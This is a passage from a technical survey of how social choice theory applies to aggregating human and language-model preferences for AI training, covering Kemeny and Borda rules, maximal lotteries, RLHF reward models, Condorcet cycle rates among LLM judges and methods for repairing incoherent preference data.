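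Even checking a proposed answer is hard. Madarasi proves that deciding whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete with three raters. Deciding whether a given option comes first in some Kemeny ranking is complete for $\Theta_2^p$, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with one batch of queries to an NP solver.

All these hard cases have pairs that split exactly two to one. If more than two thirds of the raters support every majority preference, the problem becomes easy. Suppose three of these majority preferences formed a cycle. Fewer than a third of the raters would dissent from each one, so at least one rater would hold all three, which a coherent rater can't do. The majority preferences therefore contain no cycles, and sorting the options by them gives the only Kemeny ranking.

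Approximation is also easy in principle. Picking one rater's ranking at random gives, on average, at most twice as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking, because the distance between two raters' rankings is at most the sum of their distances from the Kemeny ranking. Ailon, Charikar and Newman reduced the ratio to 4/3 with linear programming, and Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's scheme can achieve any fixed ratio above 1. But these ratios also count the disagreements that no ordering can avoid. For the seven raters, a factor of two allows 16 disagreements, while even the worst ordering, CBA, has only 13.

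### Dodgson's and Young's rules

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by majority. Dodgson's and Young's rules look for the option closest to being one. Dodgson's rule counts the swaps of adjacent options needed in the rankings. A needs only one swap, of C and A in a single ranking, while B and C need two each. Young's rule counts the raters who must be left out. A wins after leaving out the two raters who chose BCA, while B and C can each win only after leaving out four.

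Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved in 1997 that finding the winner under Dodgson's rule is $\Theta_2^p$-complete, and Rothe and colleagues proved the same for Young's rule in 2003. The two rules differ in how well they can be approximated. In 2009 Caragiannis and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the number of swaps an option needs under Dodgson's rule. For $m$ options, its estimate is at most $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(m-1)$ times the true number, or about 2.8 times for ten options and 5.2 times for a hundred. They also proved that, for Young's rule, approximating the largest number of raters one can keep is NP-hard within any factor.

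### What Borda gives up

The Borda rule gives an option one point for each option a rater places below it. A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets 6. This only requires counting, and it produces the same ordering HodgeRank would give for the majority margins.

For the seven raters, these scores explain only 14% of the squared margins, and the cyclic component accounts for the rest. If that component were zero, ordering by score would agree with every majority. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) notes that Kemeny's rule would then be easy to compute. Borda is fast because it discards the cyclic component that makes Kemeny's rule hard to compute.

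One drawback of Borda is that it may reject the majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red beats blue by 7 points to 6, but without green, blue would win by 3 to 2.

Near-copies cause a similar problem. If a developer adds C′, a slightly worse paraphrase of C that every rater places directly below C, the seven raters' Borda scores become 13 for C, 12 for B, 11 for A and 6 for C′. This reverses the order of A, B and C. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this is a realistic concern. Kemeny's rule still puts A first after one paraphrase, but puts B first after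 three.

### Maximal lotteries

Let $m_{xy}$ be the number of raters who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. A maximal lottery gives each option $x$ a probability $p_x$ such that

$$\sum_x p_x\, m_{xy} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } y.$$

These are linear inequalities, so linear programming can find a solution in polynomial time. A solution always exists, because the probabilities are an optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player picks an option and the payoff is the majority margin.

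For the seven raters, the lottery must not lose on average to A, B or C. C beats A by one vote and B loses to A by three, so avoiding a loss to A requires C to be at least three times as likely as B. A loses to C by one vote and B beats C by three, so avoiding a loss to C requires A to be at most three times as likely as B. Avoiding a loss to B requires A to be at least as likely as C. Together, these conditions give A, B and C probabilities of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. C ties with A for the highest probability here, although it comes last under both Kemeny and Borda.

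A maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner probability 1, and adding the paraphrase C′ changes nothing. However, it doesn't produce an ordering, and a system that follows it may answer the same question differently each time.

The probabilities also don't measure how many people support each option. An option that 51% of people prefer to every alternative gets all the probability, and the options the other 49% prefer get none. B and C are each the first choice of two of the seven raters, but B gets a third of C's probability.

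### What reward training does with pooled data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly under a reward model. If the reward model follows Bradley–Terry and the data come from many people, the training amounts to a Borda vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for any hidden influence on people's judgments, such as the rater's identity.

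When every pair of one person's options has been compared, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by wins. The survey by Halpern and colleagues applies the same argument to data pooled from many people, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer any score. The resulting ranking follows the answers' Borda scores, which depend on which answers the developer happens to sample, so the problem with paraphrases arises here too.

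For the seven raters, the fitted rewards are about 0.19 for A, 0 for B and −0.19 for C. The model gives A a 59% chance of beating C, although four of the seven raters prefer C. Further training then turns small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. The standard formulation multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls the strength of the training, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 20, A gets about 98% of the probability.

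Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority label. Training then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. The seven raters produce a three-way tie because each answer wins one contest.

### How common Condorcet cycles are

As with one person's comparisons, a reward model can reproduce every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when at least three raters rank the answers at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

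Three raters can rank three answers in 216 ways, and 12 of these, or one in 18, produce a cycle in the majority preference. If 300 answers are split into 100 separate triples and the rankings are random, the triples are independent, so the chance that none of them is cyclic is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%.

Liu and colleagues also prove the result for raters who don't rank at random, using a model in which some answers tend to rank higher than others, as long as the ratio between the strongest and the weakest stays bounded. The result depends heavily on this bound, which means that more answers always bring more close competitors. The result also concerns whether any cycle exists, even one among three bad answers that no sensible system would choose. It therefore rules out a perfect reward model under these assumptions, but it is weak evidence that reward models make serious mistakes.

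The probability of a Condorcet winner matters more for choosing an answer. Under the same model, it also approaches zero as the number of answers, $n$, grows, but more slowly. It falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three raters and almost as fast as $1/n$ with many raters.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The developer then trains a language model to win such comparisons against any rival. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal result is a maximal lottery over all possible answers. There are far too many possible texts to compute this lottery by linear programming, so in practice the training can only approximate it.

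If a Condorcet winner exists, the ideal model always gives that answer. Otherwise, if the data has no ties, it randomises among at least three answers, as Liu and colleagues prove. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, which seems overstated. In one of their examples, an answer beats three others with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote, and Nash learning gives it all the probability. The model randomises only when majorities conflict, which can happen with or without a neglected minority.

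### Rewards computed from features

Real reward models have to score answers nobody has rated, so they compute rewards from an answer's features. Linear social choice is a simplified model of this in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and each rater's ranking also follows some weighted sum. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley–Terry training and training with many similar loss functions can violate unanimous preferences in this model. Borda never violates them when each answer can be given any score.

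Suppose two thirds of the raters value detail and clarity equally, while the other third care only about having less detail. Answer A has detail 3 and clarity 2, B has 2 and 2, and C has 1 and 1. The first group ranks them A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A, so every pair splits two to one. The best fit spaces the three rewards equally, which with these features requires rewarding only detail and ignoring clarity. Now add near-copies of all three answers, where the copy of C has slightly less detail than C and is clearer by twice that amount. Both groups prefer this copy to C. If the copies are close enough to the originals, they hardly affect the fit, and the copy of C gets a lower reward than C because it has less detail.

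A more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this can happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with bounded weights. They describe the cause as a limited budget. Disagreement between raters keeps the rewards from growing, and common or large differences between answers then use up most of the budget.

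This argument is especially relevant when the "voters" are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because an answer could be both less helpful and more harmful than another and still get a higher reward, which violates unanimity. For linear rewards, under certain conditions, unanimity holds if the differences between the answers in each compared pair are spread evenly across all directions and are the same size. Even then, the reward can go against majority preferences. Real data won't meet this condition exactly, but developers can influence which pairs they compare.

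There are also fast methods that respect unanimity directly. One by Ge and colleagues fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some linear reward could put there without violating a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. It uses a linear program to check whether each option qualifies. The method also reproduces a coherent majority ordering whenever a linear reward can express it, but it assumes that every rater's ranking fits a linear reward.

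*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops this assumption by adding a separate correction to each answer's reward and keeping the total correction as small as possible. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method first removes a feedback arc set. The corrections exist only for answers in the data, so a second version also tries to make the linear part as accurate as possible on its own. On a data set of human judgments, that version's linear part had 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

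All of these failures are mathematical constructions, and they don't show how often large reward models override a unanimous preference in practice.

### Several rewards instead of one

A developer can also avoid combining the raters into one ordering. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models and weighting them so that, for each pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For the seven raters, three reward models with weights 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7 match the split on every pair exactly. The developer can then train a separate language model on each reward model and show users several answers, let them choose a language model, or pick one at random.

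Finding a set of rewards that exactly matches people's votes is NP-hard, even for a single question with a finite list of answers and known vote shares, because a fast method would also provide a fast test of the random utility model. But a number of rewards proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to match the votes with an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of people. The proof uses random sampling to show that such a set exists, but it gives no fast way to find one from pairwise data.

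In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, training each on the errors that remain. On four data sets, two to four models together often had a lower error than the lowest possible for a single reward that must give a definite verdict on each pair.

This standard is easy to meet on two of the data sets. Combining any reward with its exact reverse predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, which beats the best definite verdicts whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, where it was 76% and 84%, are therefore more informative.

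Like the random utility model, the method can't identify real groups of people. Even if it matches the choices between every pair of answers, it may give the wrong shares of first choices among three or more.

### The RLHF trilemma

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, a position paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), makes the much broader claim that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, run in polynomial time, and be robust to manipulation and changing conditions. It also claims that keeping representation error below 0.01 and failure probability below 0.001 for a global population requires on the order of $2^d$ operations or more, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of context.

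The claim concerns the worst case and assumes that both the population and the set of possible disturbances grow without limit. The paper says that it proves the bound, but it states the trilemma only informally and includes no proof. It also asserts that finding the worst disturbance is NP-hard without giving a reduction. Its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches". The full formula for the bound has $n$ in the denominator, and the paper elsewhere uses $n$ for the size of the population. If $n$ means the same thing here, the bound falls as the population grows, but the argument requires it to rise.

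The definitions don't match the claim either. A system counts as representative if the reward model correctly estimates how much people value its behaviour on average. A system that everyone dislikes can meet this definition if the reward model predicts that dislike. If values lie between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,000 people is enough to estimate one system's average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of population size.

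Robustness is likewise defined as a high probability of acceptable performance under random disturbances, and sampling can estimate that probability. The argument for intractability instead uses the worst possible disturbance. Protecting against every disturbance may well be NP-hard if the set of disturbances is general enough to encode 3SAT, but this doesn't establish how hard it is to protect against the disturbances that a deployed system is likely to face.

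## Incoherence in real preference data and the results of repair

The hardness results concern the worst case, so their practical importance depends on how often real preferences contain cycles and whether removing those cycles improves anything. Individual people, pooled annotators and language model judges produce very different data, so their cycle rates are not comparable.

### Individual people

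Few people choose without contradicting themselves, but the contradictions in the supermarket records were mostly small, and in the French survey a single ideal point typically fit most of a respondent's answers.

Another way to measure consistency is to ask the same question twice. If a person errs with probability $p$, independently each time, the two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the expected share of cyclic triples is half that, $p(1-p)$. Someone who changes one answer in five should therefore have about 10% cyclic triples. A much higher share would suggest that the cycles have some cause other than error. A lower share is less surprising, because people mostly change their minds about close pairs, and swapping two neighbours in an ordering creates no cycle. The study of people with ventromedial frontal damage found this kind of unstable but transitive preference.

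The data that developers use to train and test AI systems often don't allow such a check. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that AlpacaEval, a common test of chatbots, has human labels for about 650 questions but only two answers to each. A cycle needs at least three answers, so these labels can't form one.

### Pooled annotators

Annotators often disagree. Yu and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 65.7% on AlpacaEval. If annotators shared one ordering and disagreed only because of independent errors, and a different annotator judged each comparison, about 17% of triples would be cyclic, compared with 25% if answers were random. The real share is probably lower, since annotators should disagree most about close pairs.

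Larger datasets can hide incoherence. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. At least 95% of these preferences come from comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as preferred to another if it is newer and still has the higher score. Scores taken at the same moment are already in order, so comparisons derived from them can't form a cycle. The voters may well have had cyclic majority preferences among three of the comments, but the websites had reduced their votes to one number per comment before anyone collected the data.

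### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge which of two answers is better, both to produce training data and to evaluate other models. These judges can compare every pair cheaply, so most measured cycle rates are for such judges.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The models judged every pair three times on each of four criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Depending on the model and the criterion, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic. But for coherence, 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle, and for fluency the share reached 67%.

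Gupta and Kumar argue that the low overall rates conceal unreliable judgments on particular documents. The evidence supports this for Mistral Small 3.1, but much less for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% means almost one cyclic triple for every two documents. If cyclic triples were scattered at random, the overall rates on coherence would put a cycle in about 36% of documents for Llama and 54% for GPT-4o-mini. The actual figures were 33% and 47%. For Mistral, random scatter would put a cycle in 90% of documents, but only 50% had one, so its cycles were concentrated. On its worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, compared with a maximum of 20 for eight options and an average of 14 for coin tosses.

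Jahan and colleagues also tested judges and report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These look much worse than the rates for summaries, and one reason may be the way they classify triples. If a judge compares A with B and then B with C, and B wins both times or loses both times, no verdict on A and C can complete a cycle. Jahan and colleagues call such a triple "not testable". Every cyclic triple is testable, but a coherent triple is testable only if B is the middle option, which happens a third of the time if the order of the questions is arbitrary. So if the published rates are shares of testable triples, they correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

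*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of four-answer sets that contain a cycle, which ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If there are no ties, one or two of the four triples in such a set are cyclic, so between 1.3% and 4.1% of all triples are cyclic. The three studies used different models and materials, but after these conversions their rates all fall between roughly 1% and 6%.

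Two other studies give much higher numbers because they measure different things. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, asked GPT-4o to compare answers in sets of ten. They found cycles in 64% of the sets for programming problems and 38% of the sets for mathematics problems. Ten answers form 120 triples, so a set can easily contain at least one cyclic triple. All ten answers also came from the same model, and some may have been equally good, in which case a judge that has to pick a winner can only guess.

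The 68% that Yu and colleagues report for the judge Qwen2.5-Max is the share of answers that belong to a cyclic component. This measure would give 100% in the running example, because all five drafts are in one component, even though only three of the ten triples are cyclic. The judge also saw each pair in both orders, and Yu and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its verdict depended on the order. If the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, the three answers form a component that counts as non-transitive, although there is no cycle of strict preferences. Much of the 68% could therefore reflect the judge's sensitivity to presentation order.

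The last column of the table gives the approximate result for a judge that tosses a coin for every verdict. The entry for Jahan and colleagues is based on the assumption that their rates exclude untestable triples.

| Study | Options per set | What the rate counts | Judges | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | 8 | Cyclic triples | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | 8 | Documents with a cycle | 33–67% | Nearly 100% |
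| Jahan and colleagues | 3 | Cyclic triples among testable ones | 4.7–15.3% | 50% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 4 | Sets with a cycle | 5.0–8.2% | 62.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 | Sets with a cycle | 38% and 64% | Nearly 100% |
| Yu and colleagues | 7 | Answers in a cyclic component | 68% | Nearly 100% |

### Coherent judges are not always accurate

A judge with a low cycle rate is not necessarily accurate. In the tests by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the human label 69% of the time and the other two judges 68%, although their violation rates differed by a factor of three. A simple statistical model that compares weighted sums of nine quality scores also reached 68%. Unless it has a built-in preference for the first or second position, such a model can't produce a cycle.

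These figures also suggest that repair can fix little. If errors are independent, a 1.6% share of cyclic triples corresponds to an error rate of about 1.6% per comparison, but GPT-4o disagreed with people on 31% of comparisons. Its true rate of random error is probably higher than 1.6%, since errors on close pairs cause few cycles, but much of the disagreement must have other causes. Some of it is noise in the human labels, and some is consistent bias, which a search for cycles won't detect. For example, GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of the 419 disagreements.

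Rewording a judge's instructions can make it more accurate but less coherent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts with the same judge. With the most accurate prompt, the judge agreed with the correct answer 85.7% of the time and produced cycles in 6.7% of sets, compared with 76.8% and 2.3% for the least accurate prompt. They attribute this to ties, since a cautious judge often declares a tie, and fewer definite verdicts leave fewer chances for a cycle. A developer who chose the prompt with the lowest cycle rate would have chosen the least accurate one.

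### Removing cycles before reinforcement learning

The best-controlled test of repair is also from *Voting with the Graph*. The method, Topological Consensus Rewards, works on a group of answers that a language model has just produced to one question:

1. A judge compares every pair, and each definite verdict becomes an arrow.
2. A greedy method from 1993, by Eades, Lin and Smyth, puts the answers in order. It moves answers that nothing beats to the front and answers that beat nothing to the back. If neither kind is left, it takes the answer with the most wins minus losses.
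3. The method deletes every arrow that contradicts this order.
4. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows.

The language model then trains on these rewards. If every pair has a clear winner and there are no cycles, the rewards are equivalent to ordinary win rates, so repair makes a difference only in groups with cycles or ties.

With this method, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Training on unrepaired win rates gave 51.6, and so did removing comparisons at random, so the gain doesn't come just from having fewer comparisons. Reversing the comparisons that caused conflicts, instead of deleting them, gave 51.0. These controls isolate the effect of removing cycles well, but that effect is small. Each figure is an average over five training runs that varied by about one point, and a t-test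 on the published numbers gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the gain over win rates. The gain is probably real, because it appeared with each of the four judge prompts, ranging from 0.8 to 1.7 points.

HodgeRank scored 52.5. With this much variation between runs, the experiment can't show that deleting comparisons is any better than fitting scores.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also argue that the deleted arrows are mostly errors. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85% of the deleted arrows were errors, compared with 20% of all arrows. But the simulated judge had a true ordering and made independent errors, so every cycle came from a mistake. They acknowledge that the method would delete valid preferences if the cycles were genuine.

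The NP-hardness of minimum deletion doesn't matter at this scale, although the researchers give it as their reason for using a greedy method. Their groups have at most eight answers, so the exact method that builds up the best ordering from smaller sets would need to consider at most 256 subsets.

### Combining several judges

Hu and colleagues use the same greedy method to combine the verdicts of several weak judges. Their method, GED, weights each arrow by its net number of votes, then removes arrows until no cycle remains, keeping the total weight removed low. It then ranks each answer by how many others can be reached from it by following arrows.

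In the main experiment, three small models judged ten answers from Qwen2-72B to each question, and GED chose one. The chosen answers averaged 56.05 over five benchmarks, compared with 54.87 for the same method without cycle removal, and scores improved on all five. In a second experiment, four larger models judged 30 chatbots. Cycle removal raised the rank correlation with AlpacaEval's own ranking from 0.707 to 0.725.

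This comparison changes only one step, but the version without that step may be a weak baseline. Every answer in a cyclic component can reach the same answers, so the ranking rule ties them, and GED breaks ties by name. In the running example, the version without the step would pick draft A. A more natural baseline, choosing the answer with the most pairwise votes, scored 53.73, so GED did better than plain vote counting too. However, GED also combines the votes differently, and it isn't clear how much of this larger gain comes from removing cycles.

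Hu and colleagues also prove that their approach recovers the true ordering with high probability if there are enough judges, each making independent errors on fewer than half of the pairs. The theorem assumes exact repair, while the experiments use the greedy method, and it provides little assurance with only three judges. For ten answers and judges that are wrong 10% of the time, the bound requires 94 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of recovering the true ordering. Real judges also share biases, which adding more judges would not average out.

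In a third experiment, Hu and colleagues used GED to select training examples. Llama-2-7B scored 67.17 after training on the examples GED selected and 66.66 after training on those selected by the best alternative method. They did not test GED without cycle removal, so this result is not evidence that the repair helped.

### Filtering a judge's training data

ELSPR, the method by Yu and colleagues, filters the examples used to train a new judge. A strong model first compares answers from 14 chatbots. ELSPR then finds the strongly connected components, which contain the cycles, and ranks the answers in each by their number of wins. It drops every verdict that contradicts this ranking, which removes about a fifth of the data. These components are easy to find, and the method does not have to delete the fewest possible verdicts.

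Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on the filtered and unfiltered data, then tested both versions on answers from seven other chatbots. Filtering reduced the share of answers in cyclic components from 64.3% to 50.5%. Dropping a fifth of the data at random had no such effect, so the choice of examples mattered. But ELSPR also removes verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this from the effect of removing cycles.

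A judge that learns from more coherent examples can be expected to become more coherent, so a better test is whether it also becomes more accurate. The evidence for this is weak. Average agreement with human annotators rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of four questions out of about 650, and the random-removal control covered only coherence.

### Curation that does not look for cycles

The largest improvement comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which wasn't designed to remove cycles. The researchers started with 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more data, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model, found the comparisons it got wrong, and collected labels for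 similar ones. In the second stage, they kept comparisons without further annotation if the reward model confidently predicted their existing labels.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues' reward model based on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. They credit the quality of the data as well as its quantity. But the project changed the labels, the amount of data and the underlying models together, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing cycles alone.

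Still, the second stage works as a kind of repair. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so the comparisons that agree with it can't contain a cycle. Filtering by agreement therefore tends to remove cycles without a separate search for them. It can also flag a wrong label when each question has only two answers, which a search for cycles can't do. But the filter may also remove correct labels where the reward model is wrong, and those labels are the most useful for training it. This may be why the first stage concentrates human effort on the model's mistakes.

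### When repair changes almost nothing

Gupta and Kumar tested exact minimum deletion, using integer programming, on their judges' overall rankings of the eight summarisation systems by coherence. They measured agreement with human rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

| Judge | Ranking by wins | Minimum deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
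| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

Repair raised one judge's agreement with people, lowered another's and left two unchanged. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.071, which is the size of both differences. Gupta and Kumar conclude that repair adds noise, but a one-pair change in each direction can't show whether repair helps or harms. The Schulze method, a voting rule that runs in polynomial time, agreed with people as closely as minimum deletion did for all four judges.

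The most informative result is for Mistral, the judge with the highest share of cyclic triples on coherence. Its overall ranking was almost unrelated to the human one. Averaging over 30 documents should have removed most random errors, so the mismatch more likely came from a consistent but different standard, which no repair of cycles would correct. Gupta and Kumar recommend using cycles to find documents that need human attention, which seems a better use of them than automatic repair.

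### Several orderings in one model

The methods that delete comparisons treat a cycle as a mistake. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that many cycles arise because a language model switches between several coherent orderings, much as a person may switch between motives.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, using four wordings and both orders for each pair. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. In nearly all cases, the answers violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain, even within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive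 rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. In this model, each answer is either a coin toss or a Bradley–Terry choice based on one ordering drawn at random. To check for overfitting, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, and its advantage was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

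If this account is right, repair can discard real preferences. In the earlier example of an equal mix of the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of the answers support each majority preference in the cycle. Deleting one of these preferences leaves a single ordering, such as ABC, and loses the other two orderings, which together produced two thirds of the answers. This is a direct inference from the model of Chawla and colleagues, who studied prediction and not repair.

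However, a majority vote can discard orderings before any repair begins. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to many people's pooled answers to the moral dilemmas. An ordering that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the comparisons, one that protects doctors and executives for 26%, and a third for 15%. If people always followed their ordering, the first would win every majority vote and the other two would have no influence. The majority preferences would then be perfectly coherent, so the absence of cycles is not evidence that people agree.

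Some extra orderings are mistakes rather than values that a learner should preserve. City populations have one correct order, but four of the seven models seemed to rank them in several different ways. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest city in the country, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

The number of orderings is also uncertain. In tests on simulated data, the fitting method worked well with up to four orderings but was less reliable with five. Some models had estimates close to the maximum of five, and four of the fits to language models showed signs of not having converged.

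A more basic problem is that choices based on a single ordering can also violate strong stochastic transitivity, if some differences are easier to notice than others. In the earlier example of limited attention, people chose B over C 88% of the time but A over C only 60% of the time, although strong transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least 88% of the time. A mixture of orderings can reproduce these choices exactly, even though everyone in the example agrees that A is best and C is worst.

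## Deciding how much coherence to enforce

Repairing real preference data has brought small gains at best, and it can delete preferences that people actually hold. It therefore makes sense to repair only contradictions that could change a decision, and to ask people about them where possible. A workable procedure is:

1. Decide which options the learner will have to choose between, and collect comparisons among those.
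2. Split the comparison graph into strongly connected components, and leave the comparisons between components alone.
3. Repair each component exactly if it is small enough, and approximately if it isn't.
4. Keep ties and pairs that people leave unranked.
5. Find the pairs on which equally good repairs disagree.
6. Ask people about those pairs if the answer could change what the learner does.
7. Test the result on comparisons that played no part in the repair.

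### Which options need an order

If a system only has to pick the best answer to each prompt, coherence within each prompt is enough. Developers who train reward models usually compare several answers to the same prompt. With 1,000 prompts and eight answers to each, this gives 28,000 pairs. Putting all 8,000 answers into one ordering would involve about 32 million pairs, nearly all of them between answers to different prompts. Comparisons within prompts can't determine how answers to different prompts rank against each other, because adding a constant to the scores of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices within prompts.

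Coherence within each situation isn't enough when decisions compete with each other. A hospital may have a coherent ordering of treatments for each patient and still not know which patient should get the last bed. A learner that plans across many situations needs comparisons between them, which is the main argument for a global ordering.

Even among competing options, many pairs can stay open. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a criterion for when to ask. Let $P$ be the recorded preferences, $\text{Comp}(P)$ the complete rankings that fit them, and $\Gamma(p)$ the acceptable actions under ranking $p$. The system can act without asking if

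$$\bigcap_{p \in \text{Comp}(P)} \Gamma(p) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if some action is acceptable under every ranking.

The same test works for rival repairs. In the running example, if only A, D and E are available, all five smallest repairs rank A first, so the learner can choose A. If C is also available, three repairs rank A first and two rank C first, so the learner should ask.

### When hardness matters

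The exact method that builds the best ordering from smaller sets tries every member of every set in last place. Each of the $n$ options belongs to half of the $2^n$ sets, so there are $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ cases. The times in the table assume a computer that handles a billion cases per second.

| Options | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | 10 million | 0.01 seconds |
| 30 | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 16 seconds |
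| 40 | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | 6 hours |
| 60 | $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 1,100 years |

Ranking eight answers for each of 1,000 prompts requires checking about a million cases in total. Ranking all 8,000 answers in a single list requires checking a number of cases that has more than 2,400 digits.

Running time depends on the size of the largest component, not the total number of options. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) gives running times for a variant of Kemeny's rule that also considers larger sets of options. With 18 options, the exact method took about 71 seconds. Splitting the options first cut the average to about half a second when the rankings were fairly similar, because the largest component had only about four options. When the rankings were almost random, the largest component had about 17 options, and the average was still 62 seconds.

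Integer programming can handle much larger components if a developer first fixes the order of as many pairs as possible. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) does this for pooled rankings. Suppose a majority prefers X to Y, but some ranking puts Y above X with other options in between. Moving Y just below X, or X just above Y, satisfies that majority but may cause a loss by going against other majorities that involve the options in between. If the majority for X is larger than the maximum possible value of some weighted average of the two moves' losses, at least one of the moves improves the ranking, so X must come before Y in every Kemeny ranking. Each fixed pair limits what can lie between other options, so repeating the test fixes more pairs.

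On a laptop, Phung and Hamel solved more than 5,300 collections of real rankings this way, many with several hundred options. Only four exceeded the 300-second limit. In simulations with 500 options and ten voters, the result depended on how much the voters agreed. If each voter ordered neighbouring options correctly 54% of the time, the method reduced the largest block from about 206 options to 30. At 51%, the largest block still had about 496 options.

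NP-hardness is therefore rarely an obstacle when people have ranked a list of options and agree to some extent. For a large tournament with few contradictions, a developer can also use Feige's algorithm, which first works out which options could occupy each place. Otherwise, the developer can rank options by wins and then move one at a time as long as this improves the ranking, or fit scores if many comparisons are missing.

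No method can put all the outcomes a powerful system could affect into a single order by going through every pair, because outcomes described by just forty yes-or-no features already form about $6 \times 10^{23}$ pairs. The learner has to compute scores from features instead, and finding the feature weights that violate the fewest comparisons is itself NP-hard.

### Deleting, scoring or keeping several orderings

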